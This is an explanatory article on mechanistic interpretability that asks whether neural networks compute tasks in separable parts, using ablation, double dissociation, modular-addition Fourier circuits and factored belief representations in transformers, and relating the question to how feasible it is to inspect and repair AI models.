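# Whether neural networks split problems into separate parts, and whether that helps oversight

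## What would it mean for a network to split a problem into separate parts?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, so nobody knows in advance how the work is divided inside it. A language model that can both add numbers and conjugate verbs may contain two procedures that a researcher could study, alter or switch off one at a time, or the two may overlap so much that changing one disturbs the other. The difference matters for the oversight of AI systems because many proposals for inspecting or repairing a model from the inside rest on the assumption that it has separate parts.

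### The parts of a transformer

When a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. These vary from one input to the next, while the network's weights stay fixed. The smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

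Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a kind of network called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describe it as a shared channel that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens: as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, one set of weights in a head determines which position to read from, and another determines what to copy from there. MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron") work on one token at a time. They spread the vector over a much larger number of neurons, apply the nonlinear function, and squeeze the result back to its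 old size. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the token itself, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP block. An attention head or a whole MLP block counts as one component. Each component contributes a separate term to the sum, but it also reads a stream that already contains everything written before it, so removing one term changes the inputs of all the components that follow.

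Researchers can choose how finely to divide a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five small language models, which have between 234 and 1,188 components each, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Even neurons seldom match single concepts, and many respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny trained networks. Superposition appeared once the network had a ReLU at its output, and it works best when few features are present at once, because then they rarely interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can come to respond to several concepts for other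 reasons.

The basic experiment on all these units is ablation, which means switching off a part and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers can set the part's activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on a slightly different input with a different answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the last of these and checks it against the other two. Researchers also use ablation, or an approximation that takes less computation, to find a circuit, a small set of a model's units that is causally responsible for some behaviour. They usually test whether the circuit is necessary (the behaviour suffers without it) and sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). Removing any set of units probably makes a network worse, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the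 removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of components.

### Separate storage, separate processing, separate weights

A claim that a network keeps two things separate can mean three different things. It can mean that the network represents each quantity along its own directions in activation space, which is a factored representation. It can mean that the network processes them separately, so that one part can change or disappear without affecting what the others do, which is a factored computation. Or it can mean that no weight is used for both. People often infer separate processing from separate storage, and separate weights from separate processing, but neither inference is valid.

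A network can store two pieces of information separately and still process them together. Suppose a network stores an object's colour along one direction and its shape along another. The next MLP block has four neurons, which fire for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, so each neuron responds to a combination of colour and shape. The network adds the outputs of the two red neurons to determine whether the object is red, and those of the two square neurons to determine whether it is a square. Switching off the red-square neuron would therefore make both answers wrong for any red square.

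A network may also store structure that it doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research group Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical model with two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve. If the model treats the inputs as independent, the curve will still show up in its activations, and a researcher who studies them will find a striking pattern that the model never uses.

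It is just as easy to miss structure that is there. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to classify its inputs in two ways, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%, although the network used the two in the same way. Methods that look for the largest sources of variation would find the easy feature and could easily miss the hard one. The paper's extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. Every step is orderly, but the intermediate results mean nothing to an observer without the key. The paper adds that the technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be part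 of why learning systems tend towards plainer formats.

Separate processing does not require separate weights either. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on fifty image-recognition tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. Ordinarily, training on each new task overwrites what the network learned from the old ones. Cheung and colleagues gave each task a key, a random pattern of plus and minus ones, and multiplied the inputs of every layer by it. With the right key, the weights act as the model for that task, and the other forty-nine models add only faint noise. Average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 97.6%, against 61.8% for the ordinary network, so fifty procedures could share the same weights with almost no interference. Because the researchers supplied the keys, the experiment shows that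 such an arrangement is possible but does not show how often training finds one unaided.

*Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* works out how many circuits can be packed this way without keys. Its construction embeds small circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network D neurons wide, with at most z of them active at a time. Up to constants and logarithms, the most that fit is D²/(z²d²). For a network 1,000 neurons wide, with circuits 10 neurons wide and two active at once, that comes to roughly 2,500 circuits, whereas giving each its own neurons would allow 100. Sharing neurons adds noise, because signals from active circuits leak into idle ones and come back in the next layer as errors, which swamp the result if too many circuits run together. A network can hold many more separate features than it can process separately, because the number of features a layer can hold grows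 exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square.

It is not yet clear how much of this happens in trained networks. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it likely happens in one toy network, which was trained to compute more nonlinear functions than it has hidden neurons. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) considers it highly unlikely that each circuit in a real model uses separate weights, since that would limit how many circuits the model could hold.

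Separate weights don't guarantee separate storage, because two MLP blocks that share no weights still write to the same residual stream and can write along the same direction.

### Double dissociation and the specificity gap

Neurologists had to prove that parts were separate long before computer scientists did. Their standard evidence is the double dissociation. In the textbook example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. A network shows a double dissociation if removing part 1 harms task A but not task B, while removing part 2 harms B but not A.

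An example with invented numbers shows why both halves are necessary. Suppose that removing part 1 lowers accuracy by 40 points on task A and only 3 on task B. Part 1 may belong to A, or both tasks may draw on one common resource, with A more sensitive to its loss. Now suppose that removing part 2 lowers accuracy by 35 points on B and only 2 on A. A common resource can't explain both results, because A's scores imply that the first removal reduced it more, while B's imply that the second did. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of this, assuming only that more of the resource never makes either task worse.

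So a double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, but it does not prove that the system consists of modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which networks without separable components, at least in the strong sense, still produced double dissociations. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, a model of human memory without dedicated verbal and spatial modules fit reasonably well to data that psychologists often cite as evidence for such modules. The sizes of the effects and the number of tasks therefore matter too.

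A single summary number is useful when there are many tasks. Li and Subramani define a task's specificity gap as the accuracy it loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other tasks' circuits is removed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removing task A's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points and removing task B's circuit lowers it by 2. The gap is 58. If the figures are 60 and 59, the gap is only 1, and we learn little about A from its "own" circuit, which is probably machinery that every task needs. That circuit would still easily pass a test of necessity. In real language models, the gap depends heavily on whether the circuits consist of components or of neurons.

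The gap can mislead in two ways. First, it uses an average, which can hide one other circuit that A depends on heavily. Suppose removing A's own circuit lowers A's score by 60 points, and removing each of three other circuits lowers it by 2, 10 and 48. The average for the other three is 20, so the gap is 40, which seems large even though removing one of them harms A nearly as much as removing its own. Second, the gap for A measures only damage to A. Suppose removing A's circuit lowers A's score by 60 points and B's by 55, while removing B's circuit lowers A's by 2 and B's by 50. The gap for A is 58, but anyone who deletes A's circuit to get rid of A will also badly damage B. The problem shows up only in the gap for B, which is minus 5.

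### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Both tests need candidate parts to remove, and single neurons may be the wrong candidates. A small calculation makes the point. Suppose that a network has to hold two quantities, x and y, and that two neurons hold them in mixed form:

n₁ = (x + y)/√2  and  n₂ = (x − y)/√2

The later layers recover x as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and y as (n₁ − n₂)/√2. If x is 3 and y is 1, n₁ is about 2.83 and n₂ is about 1.41. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the later layers compute x as 1 and y as −1. Setting the second to zero instead makes them compute 2 for both. Both values are wrong in each case, so a researcher who ablates neurons will conclude that x and y can't be separated.

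Yet x has its own direction, the diagonal along which both neurons increase equally. Removing that direction means subtracting x/√2 from each neuron, which leaves 0.71 and −0.71. The later layers then read x as 0 and y as 1, so only x has been removed. The two quantities were already separate, but along axes rotated 45 degrees from those of the neurons.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this observation into a three-level scale. At the strictest level, the two tasks use different neurons, so sorting the neurons into groups separates them. At the next level, a rotation of the activations separates them, as in the example. At the loosest level, separating them takes a general invertible linear map, which may stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them. At each level, the map has to split the activations into a subspace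 (a set of directions) for task A, another for task B, and a remainder for everything else. To ablate a subspace, one applies the map, sets that subspace's coordinates to zero and maps back. Each level allows all the maps that the stricter levels allow, so the strictest level that works describes how the network has laid out the two tasks. With this method, Saha and colleagues found networks in which the tasks look mixed neuron by neuron but can be separated along other directions.

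The general map is necessary when the directions for x and y are not at right angles. Suppose two neurons hold n₁ = x + 0.6y and n₂ = 0.8y. If x is 3 and y is 1, their values are 3.6 and 0.8. The later layers recover y as 1.25n₂ and x as n₁ − 0.75n₂. Setting n₂ to zero deletes y but shifts x from 3 to 3.6, and no rotation gives axes that work cleanly for both. Changing coordinates to n₁ − 0.75n₂ and 1.25n₂, setting the second to zero and mapping back removes y and leaves x at exactly 3. If two directions nearly coincide, though, the map must magnify the tiny difference between them, along with any noise. That is a good reason to limit how unevenly the map may stretch different directions, as Saha and colleagues do.

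The natural level at which to look for parts depends on where in the network one looks. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes defined by individual neurons are meaningful. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing singles out the coordinate axes in the residual stream, so features there may lie along any direction.

The looser levels also make it easier to mistake separate storage for separate processing. In the layer just before the output, a general linear map can separate almost any two answers, since the network reads each one off along its own direction. In the colour-and-shape network, for example, one can delete the finished answer about colour and keep the one about shape, although the same four neurons worked out both. Being able to separate answers at that point therefore does not show whether the network computed them separately.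 A successful intervention on a subspace can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates that changing a subspace may alter a model's behaviour in the intended way by activating a dormant parallel pathway that does not normally produce the behaviour.

### What separation would be good for, and the case against it

If a network keeps a skill or a piece of knowledge in a separate part, an overseer might be able to watch that part to learn what the network is doing with it, change the part to correct one behaviour without disturbing others, or remove the part and leave everything else intact. Watching may need only separate storage, provided that the network does not also keep the information somewhere the monitor fails to look. Changing a behaviour without side effects requires separate processing. Removal requires that too, and is simplest when the weights are separate,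 because then someone can delete them. Separation may still not be enough, because Barez and colleagues warn that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not automatically give control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the one that a researcher disables.

There is also a serious argument against separation. Research on learning several tasks at once has long treated shared representations as an advantage. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), sharing makes learning faster and improves performance on new cases, because what the network learns for one task helps with the next. But tasks that share representations interfere with each other when they run at the same time. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found this trade-off in experiments on deep networks. It also mentions that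 a trained network, unlike a brain, can be copied so that each copy runs one task. The need to multitask is therefore a weak reason to separate tasks in software, and the case for separation has to rest mostly on oversight.

Li and Subramani raise a similar possibility about language models. Training may favour general-purpose operations, such as finding an earlier item in the text and linking it to a new one. These operations serve many tasks and let a model handle new contexts. If that is right, we should expect a capable network to have a specificity gap near zero, and forcing it to handle tasks separately could make it worse at them.

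## What do networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication learn?

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number n and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 gives 2. The inputs and the answer are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, so there are only n² possible pairs of inputs, and researchers can test a network on all of them. They also understand the mathematics completely, which makes this one of the few tasks where they can say, almost neuron by neuron, what a trained network does.

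Modular addition has a textbook solution with separate parts when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 15 = 3 × 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, one can add modulo 3, add modulo 5, and combine the results instead of adding modulo 15. For 7 + 11, the inputs are 1 and 2 modulo 3, which sum to 0, and 2 and 1 modulo 5, which sum to 3. The only number from 0 to 14 with remainder 0 modulo 3 and remainder 3 modulo 5 is 3, which is the right answer because 18 − 15 = 3.

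This is a factored computation, because neither small sum depends on the other. Both are needed, because without the sum modulo 3, one would have to guess among 3, 8 and 13. If n is prime, the theorem can't be used to split the problem.

### Circles and a vote

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a small transformer does instead. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo the prime 113. It soon memorised its training examples, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer new sums, a delay researchers call grokking. The procedure it learned has three steps.

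First, the network places each number a at a point on a circle:

E_a = (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

The whole number f is the frequency, which is how many times the point travels round the circle as a runs from 0 to n − 1. The network uses five circles with different frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of a possible 56), so each number has a different position on each circle.

Second, the network adds the angles of the two inputs on each circle. The attention heads and the MLP block do this by multiplying coordinates, using the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and its counterpart for the sine. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around.

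Third, the output layer gives every candidate answer k a score, which is a sum over the frequencies:

score(k) = Σ_f cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when k is the right answer, so the right answer always gets the highest total.

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but using several makes the result less sensitive to noise, because a wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency rarely does so at all of them. With n = 59 and only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/59), or about 0.994, so a little noise could reverse the order. If frequency 8 is added, the neighbours score only 0.66 at that frequency, and the best wrong answers are now the ones seven steps away, with a total of 1.68 against 2 for the right answer. The margin grows from 0.006 to 0.32.

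Training seems to avoid solutions with a single circle. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes several attempts to force one, such as suppressing all but one frequency at the start of training, but none produced a network that naturally settled on one.

### Clock and pizza

The procedure above is nicknamed the "clock". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Zhong and colleagues found what looked like an alternative in 2023 and named it the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

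A clock face shows the difference between adding angles and averaging points. At frequency 1 with n = 12, the number 2 sits at 60 degrees and 4 at 120 degrees. Adding the angles gives 180 degrees, the position of 6. Averaging the points gives a point at 90 degrees, a little inside the circle, and a later layer has to double the angle to get the answer. Averaging fails when the inputs lie opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A pizza network therefore needs other circles, on which the same two numbers are not opposite.

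Zhong and colleagues associated the clock with ordinary attention and the pizza with attention fixed to weight all positions equally, and they reported that one network could contain both. If so, interpreting one network would tell us little about the next, even on a task this simple. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed two networks that Zhong's group had released, one of each kind. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each neuron's total input before its nonlinear function. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the disc that averaging produces. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

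That conclusion is about how the networks reach the angle sum. The sum itself appears later, in the MLP activations, where Nanda and colleagues could read cos(2πf(a + b)/n) and the matching sine for all five frequencies, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. So the networks differ less than the two names suggest, and all of them finish with the same kind of vote.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two inputs side by side. Its neurons' inputs were spread about equally across four dimensions, two for a and two for b. This is a factored representation, but the network still had to combine the two numbers because the answer always depends on both.

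### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues initially guessed that networks would learn the Chinese remainder theorem whenever n could be factored. The theorem works with cosets, which here are sets of numbers that leave the same remainder. When a circle's frequency divides n, each point on the circle corresponds to an exact coset. For n = 66 and frequency 11, for example, the position of a depends only on its remainder modulo 6, so 0, 6, 12 and so on all land on the same point.

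For n = 67, which is prime, frequency 11 gives almost the same picture. Adding 6 to a number moves it 66/67 of the way around the circle. So 0, 6, 12 and 18 land close together but not on the same point, and a neuron that responds strongly to 0 responds nearly as strongly to 6 and a little less to 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding up the scores picks out the number where these cosets overlap. They call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, and it covers clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer networks.

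It also explains why the modulus matters so little. Across 100,000 networks trained on sums modulo 89, a prime, and 100,000 trained on sums modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, every frequency turned up about equally often, so the networks did not favour the ones that would have given exact cosets. For n = 66, however, all the architectures tested favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, and some of those frequencies needed fewer neurons. Even with composite moduli, a network often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that matched no exact coset, so training evidently does not reliably produce the textbook factorisation when one is available.

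The number of frequencies grows very slowly with n. McCracken and colleagues model the frequencies as random draws and derive how many are needed, m, for the right answer to beat every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. Their ratio is 4.65, so five frequencies should be enough. The right answer then scores 5, and there is at least a 90% chance that all the others score below 4.5. Making n ten times larger adds only about two frequencies, because each new circle sharply reduces the chance that any particular wrong answer comes close to the right one on every circle.

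The formula is a rough guide because its derivation approximates the cosine in a way that is accurate only near its peak. Without the last simplification, the same derivation gives a 94% chance with four frequencies. But the logarithmic growth agreed well with experiments on moduli up to 4,999.

One important exception is that networks with a single hidden layer learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies when they receive each number as a plain label, without a trainable embedding. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why.

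### How each neuron ends up with one frequency

The training data doesn't specify any frequencies, and a new network's random weights contain a little of every one. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a neuron comes to specialise in one frequency. They track the strength of each frequency in a neuron's input and output weights, using a network with one hidden layer. A frequency grows faster if it is already strong, and if its phase (the position of the wave's peak) in the output weights is close to twice its phase in the input weights. A small initial advantage therefore compounds, and the leading frequency grows exponentially faster than the rest until it is the only one left. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

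This contest happens separately in each neuron, so a large enough network covers many frequencies. In experiments with n = 23 and 512 neurons, all 11 possible frequencies appeared. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancel when the network adds their outputs.

However, the frequencies are not always independent. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on sums modulo 91, frequency 14 was less likely to appear if frequency 7 was present. Such related frequencies tend to boost the same wrong answers, so having both is less useful.

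### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, there must be an identity element that changes nothing (0 for addition), and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, but unlike in addition, the result of combining two shuffles can depend on their order.

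Mathematicians often describe a group by assigning a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken into smaller ones. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are exactly the frequencies. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use irreducible representations for other groups too, by turning the inputs into matrices, multiplying them, and reading off the answer. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

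For shuffles, one example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move card 1 to position 5. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to position 3, and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, the combined shuffle is in that coset. Knowing this cuts the number of possible answers from 120 to 24, much as knowing a sum's remainder modulo 3 narrows down its possible values.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart. A 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones can represent a shuffle of five cards, with each entry recording whether a given card moves to a given position. Apart from a constant, each entry belongs entirely to one irreducible representation. So a neuron that detects a coset may also be confined to one representation, and the concentration of a network's weights on a few representations does not show that it multiplies matrices.

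McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation. They point out that some of their trained embeddings contained weights above 2, which cannot be entries of a rotation matrix. They conjecture that networks will learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they have not tested the many groups whose structure lies between those of modular addition and shuffles.

Two proofs from 2026 show that training finds irreducible representations, at least in idealised networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) proves that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. The proof assumes two layers, neurons that square their input, and training on every possible pair. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) studies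 networks that combine a sequence of group elements. It proves that a two-layer network that starts with tiny weights learns the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each is present in the encoding of the inputs. Neither result settles the dispute, because a neuron with one representation can still be a coset detector.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tried a less laborious approach than full reverse engineering. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). The probes generally did much better on real subgroups than on random sets of the same size, although the networks had been given no explicit information about subgroups. But the results varied a lot. On some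 networks that had mastered the task, the probes scored close to chance, and in transformers trained on shuffles of five cards, they detected the target subgroup only when training had taken a long time to converge. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

The same study found no sign that networks treat the identity element as special. Accuracy on sums involving the identity rose in step with accuracy on everything else. When the researchers left an element g out of training, no network reliably predicted that combining g with the identity gives g. They caution that their tests may have been too crude to detect the concept. Still, the circles suggest a simple explanation. Adding 0 means rotating by zero degrees, which the network handles in the same way as every other rotation, so it doesn't need the separate rule people learn, that adding 0 changes nothing.

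### What happens when a frequency is removed

Each frequency gives a partial answer to the same question. If the account above is right, removing one frequency should reduce the margin between the right answer and the others, but the network should still answer correctly until the margin is smaller than the noise. In the textbook method, by contrast, losing the sum modulo 3 would cut accuracy on sums modulo 15 to a third.

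Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, ran this test on a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. The network had learned to add modulo 113 using six frequencies. Rangamani removed each frequency by itself, then removed them cumulatively.

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without this frequency | Accuracy without this one and all those above |
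|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

No single frequency matters much, and the network can lose two of the six without making a mistake. Accuracy falls sharply as more are removed, reaching chance when none are left. The results fit the prediction well, though the cumulative test removed frequencies in only one order.

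Nanda and colleagues measured loss, which rises as a network gives the right answer less probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

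Most of these experiments intervened at or near the output, so they confirm that the vote exists but, as in the colour-and-shape example, they do not show that the network computed the votes separately. In Rangamani's experiments on earlier layers, removing everything associated with one frequency also weakened others and lowered accuracy.

The neurons provide better evidence of separate processing. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. The output weights of each group of neurons sharing a frequency also contained only that frequency. Replacing all 433 neurons with idealised single-frequency formulas did not affect accuracy and raised the loss by only 3%. On Saha and colleagues' proposed scale, these frequencies are mostly separate at the strictest level, because sorting the neurons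 is enough to tell them apart.

The division isn't perfect. About a quarter of the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on sums modulo 91 contained a few neurons that mix several related frequencies. Deleting those neurons barely affected accuracy in the network where they tried it. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a transformer trained on modular subtraction had several non-key frequencies whose removal still hurt performance. The paper found no such frequencies for addition, so even a closely related task can have a less clean solution.

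The frequencies come close to being a factored computation, but they are not separate skills, because the network has only one task and every sum uses every frequency. This also rules out a double dissociation. Making the network forget how to add would require finding and removing nearly all the frequencies. Someone who tested whether a frequency was necessary by removing it and measuring accuracy might wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

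### What carries over to larger models

These networks show that ordinary training can produce separable parts even when it isn't designed to. Because researchers know in such detail what the networks learn, the networks are also good for testing tools meant to find parts. Some of the findings may extend to language models. Marchetti and colleagues cite several studies that found similar Fourier features in large pretrained models doing arithmetic.

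But the conditions are unusually favourable. Five frequencies take up only ten directions, and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had a 128-dimensional residual stream, so it could represent them without superposition, which may be common in language models. McCracken and colleagues varied the number of neurons from 512 to about 16,000 and found that traces of a second frequency in a neuron were more common in the narrower networks, which hints that crowding makes neurons mix frequencies even in toy networks. Modular addition also has a perfect symmetry that makes circles the natural solution, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for writing an essay.

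Even the size of a part may reflect the training method more than the task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to add modulo 31. With a standard method, the computation in the first hidden layer occupied the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron in that layer, the computation spread over the equivalent of about 254, although the network still used the same Fourier algorithm. Accuracy on new sums fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

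The researchers deleted neurons from each network one at a time, always choosing the neuron whose removal did the most damage. The standard network dropped below 50% accuracy after losing 23 neurons, and the spread-out one after losing 61. However, the standard network took less than half as long to learn subtraction, largely because it could use its idle neurons. So when researchers find a small circuit in a trained network, they can't assume that the task needs only a few neurons. The same imbalance appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters. Under one common training setup, 24% of its MLP neurons were nearly unused, and balancing a single term in the training rule reduced this to 1.3%.

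These small networks differ from a language model most in the number of tasks they learn. Studying a network that only adds can show how training divides the work on one task among several parts, but not whether a network that has learned both arithmetic and grammar would handle them in separate parts. That depends on what the two tasks have in common and how often they occur together.

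## When does a network represent independent factors separately?

The language of a text, its topic and its tone can each change while the other two stay the same. Researchers call such properties factors. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind real text, so the most informative experiments use artificial data whose factors the researchers chose. The researchers can then calculate what a network's activations should look like if it represents the factors separately and if it doesn't.

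### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built such data from five small random processes that run side by side. Three of them have three hidden states each. At every step, each of these three stays in its current state with a probability of 70% or moves to one of the other two. It then emits one of three symbols, which matches the new state 60% of the time. The other two processes are more unusual (simulating one takes a single quantum bit of memory), and each emits one of four symbols. The five symbols together determine one token, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The network receives only the token's number, with no label showing that a token combines five symbols or that there are five processes.

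To predict the next token well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. For example, suppose a three-state process is equally likely to be in any of its states. After it emits the symbol 0, the probabilities of the states are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The probabilities always sum to 1, so any two determine the third, and two dimensions of activation space can hold every possible belief about this process. The exotic processes also need two dimensions each.

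A network could hold its beliefs about all five processes in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of states. A factored representation has a separate belief about each process, in its own subspace. If process n needs d_n probabilities (three, for every process here), the number of dimensions is:

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

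For the five processes, the joint representation takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one takes 5 × 2 = 10. Each additional process roughly triples the first number but adds only two to the second, so ten processes would take 59,048 and 20 dimensions.

The smaller representation is just as good for prediction if the factors are conditionally independent, which means that, once the token is known, the belief about each process can be updated without looking at the beliefs about the others. In symbols:

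T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x)

T^(x) is the rule for updating the joint belief after token x, and the tensor product sign ⊗ means that this rule updates the belief about each process separately. If these beliefs start out independent, the probability of any combination of states is always the product of the separate probabilities, so there is no need to store the joint probabilities.

This condition is weaker than full independence, because one process may influence another as long as the influence passes through symbols that the token reveals. For example, if the first process's symbol determines how fast the second process changes state, anyone who sees the token knows that symbol and can account for it.

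### What the transformer learned

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream 120 numbers wide, to predict the next token. They counted how many dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. The count was about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. By the same measure, a factored representation should need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135. (The joint figure is below 242 because a joint representation varies very little along many of its dimensions.) This network was too narrow to hold the full joint representation, but a network four times as wide, which had enough room, gave much the same result.

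The researchers also tested whether each process has its own dimensions, since a low count alone does not show this. They varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and counted the directions along which the activations moved. They repeated this for each process. The five counts added up to 14, and the count for all five sets of data together was 12, so the subspaces had few directions in common. The two main directions for each process were also close to perpendicular to those of the others.

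The separation begins before the first attention head. The table that turns tokens into vectors had about 12 significant dimensions, as expected if it stored the five symbols separately. Three of the symbols have three options each, which take two dimensions, and the other two have four options each, which take three, for a total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each depended on the ones before it. They were still conditionally independent, and the residual stream had 10 significant dimensions.

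Results for recurrent networks were less clear. In a simple one 32 numbers wide, 10 dimensions accounted for about 95% of the variation, but doubling the width raised the number needed to about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, also spread its activity over more dimensions than the theory predicts. Even so, a recurrent network with room for the joint representation ended up closer to the factored one. Training the internal connections may be important. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compared recurrent networks that had to accumulate evidence about hidden variables. A fully trained network kept the variables separate throughout. A network that learned only its input and output weights separated them after one observation but had thoroughly entangled them by the end.

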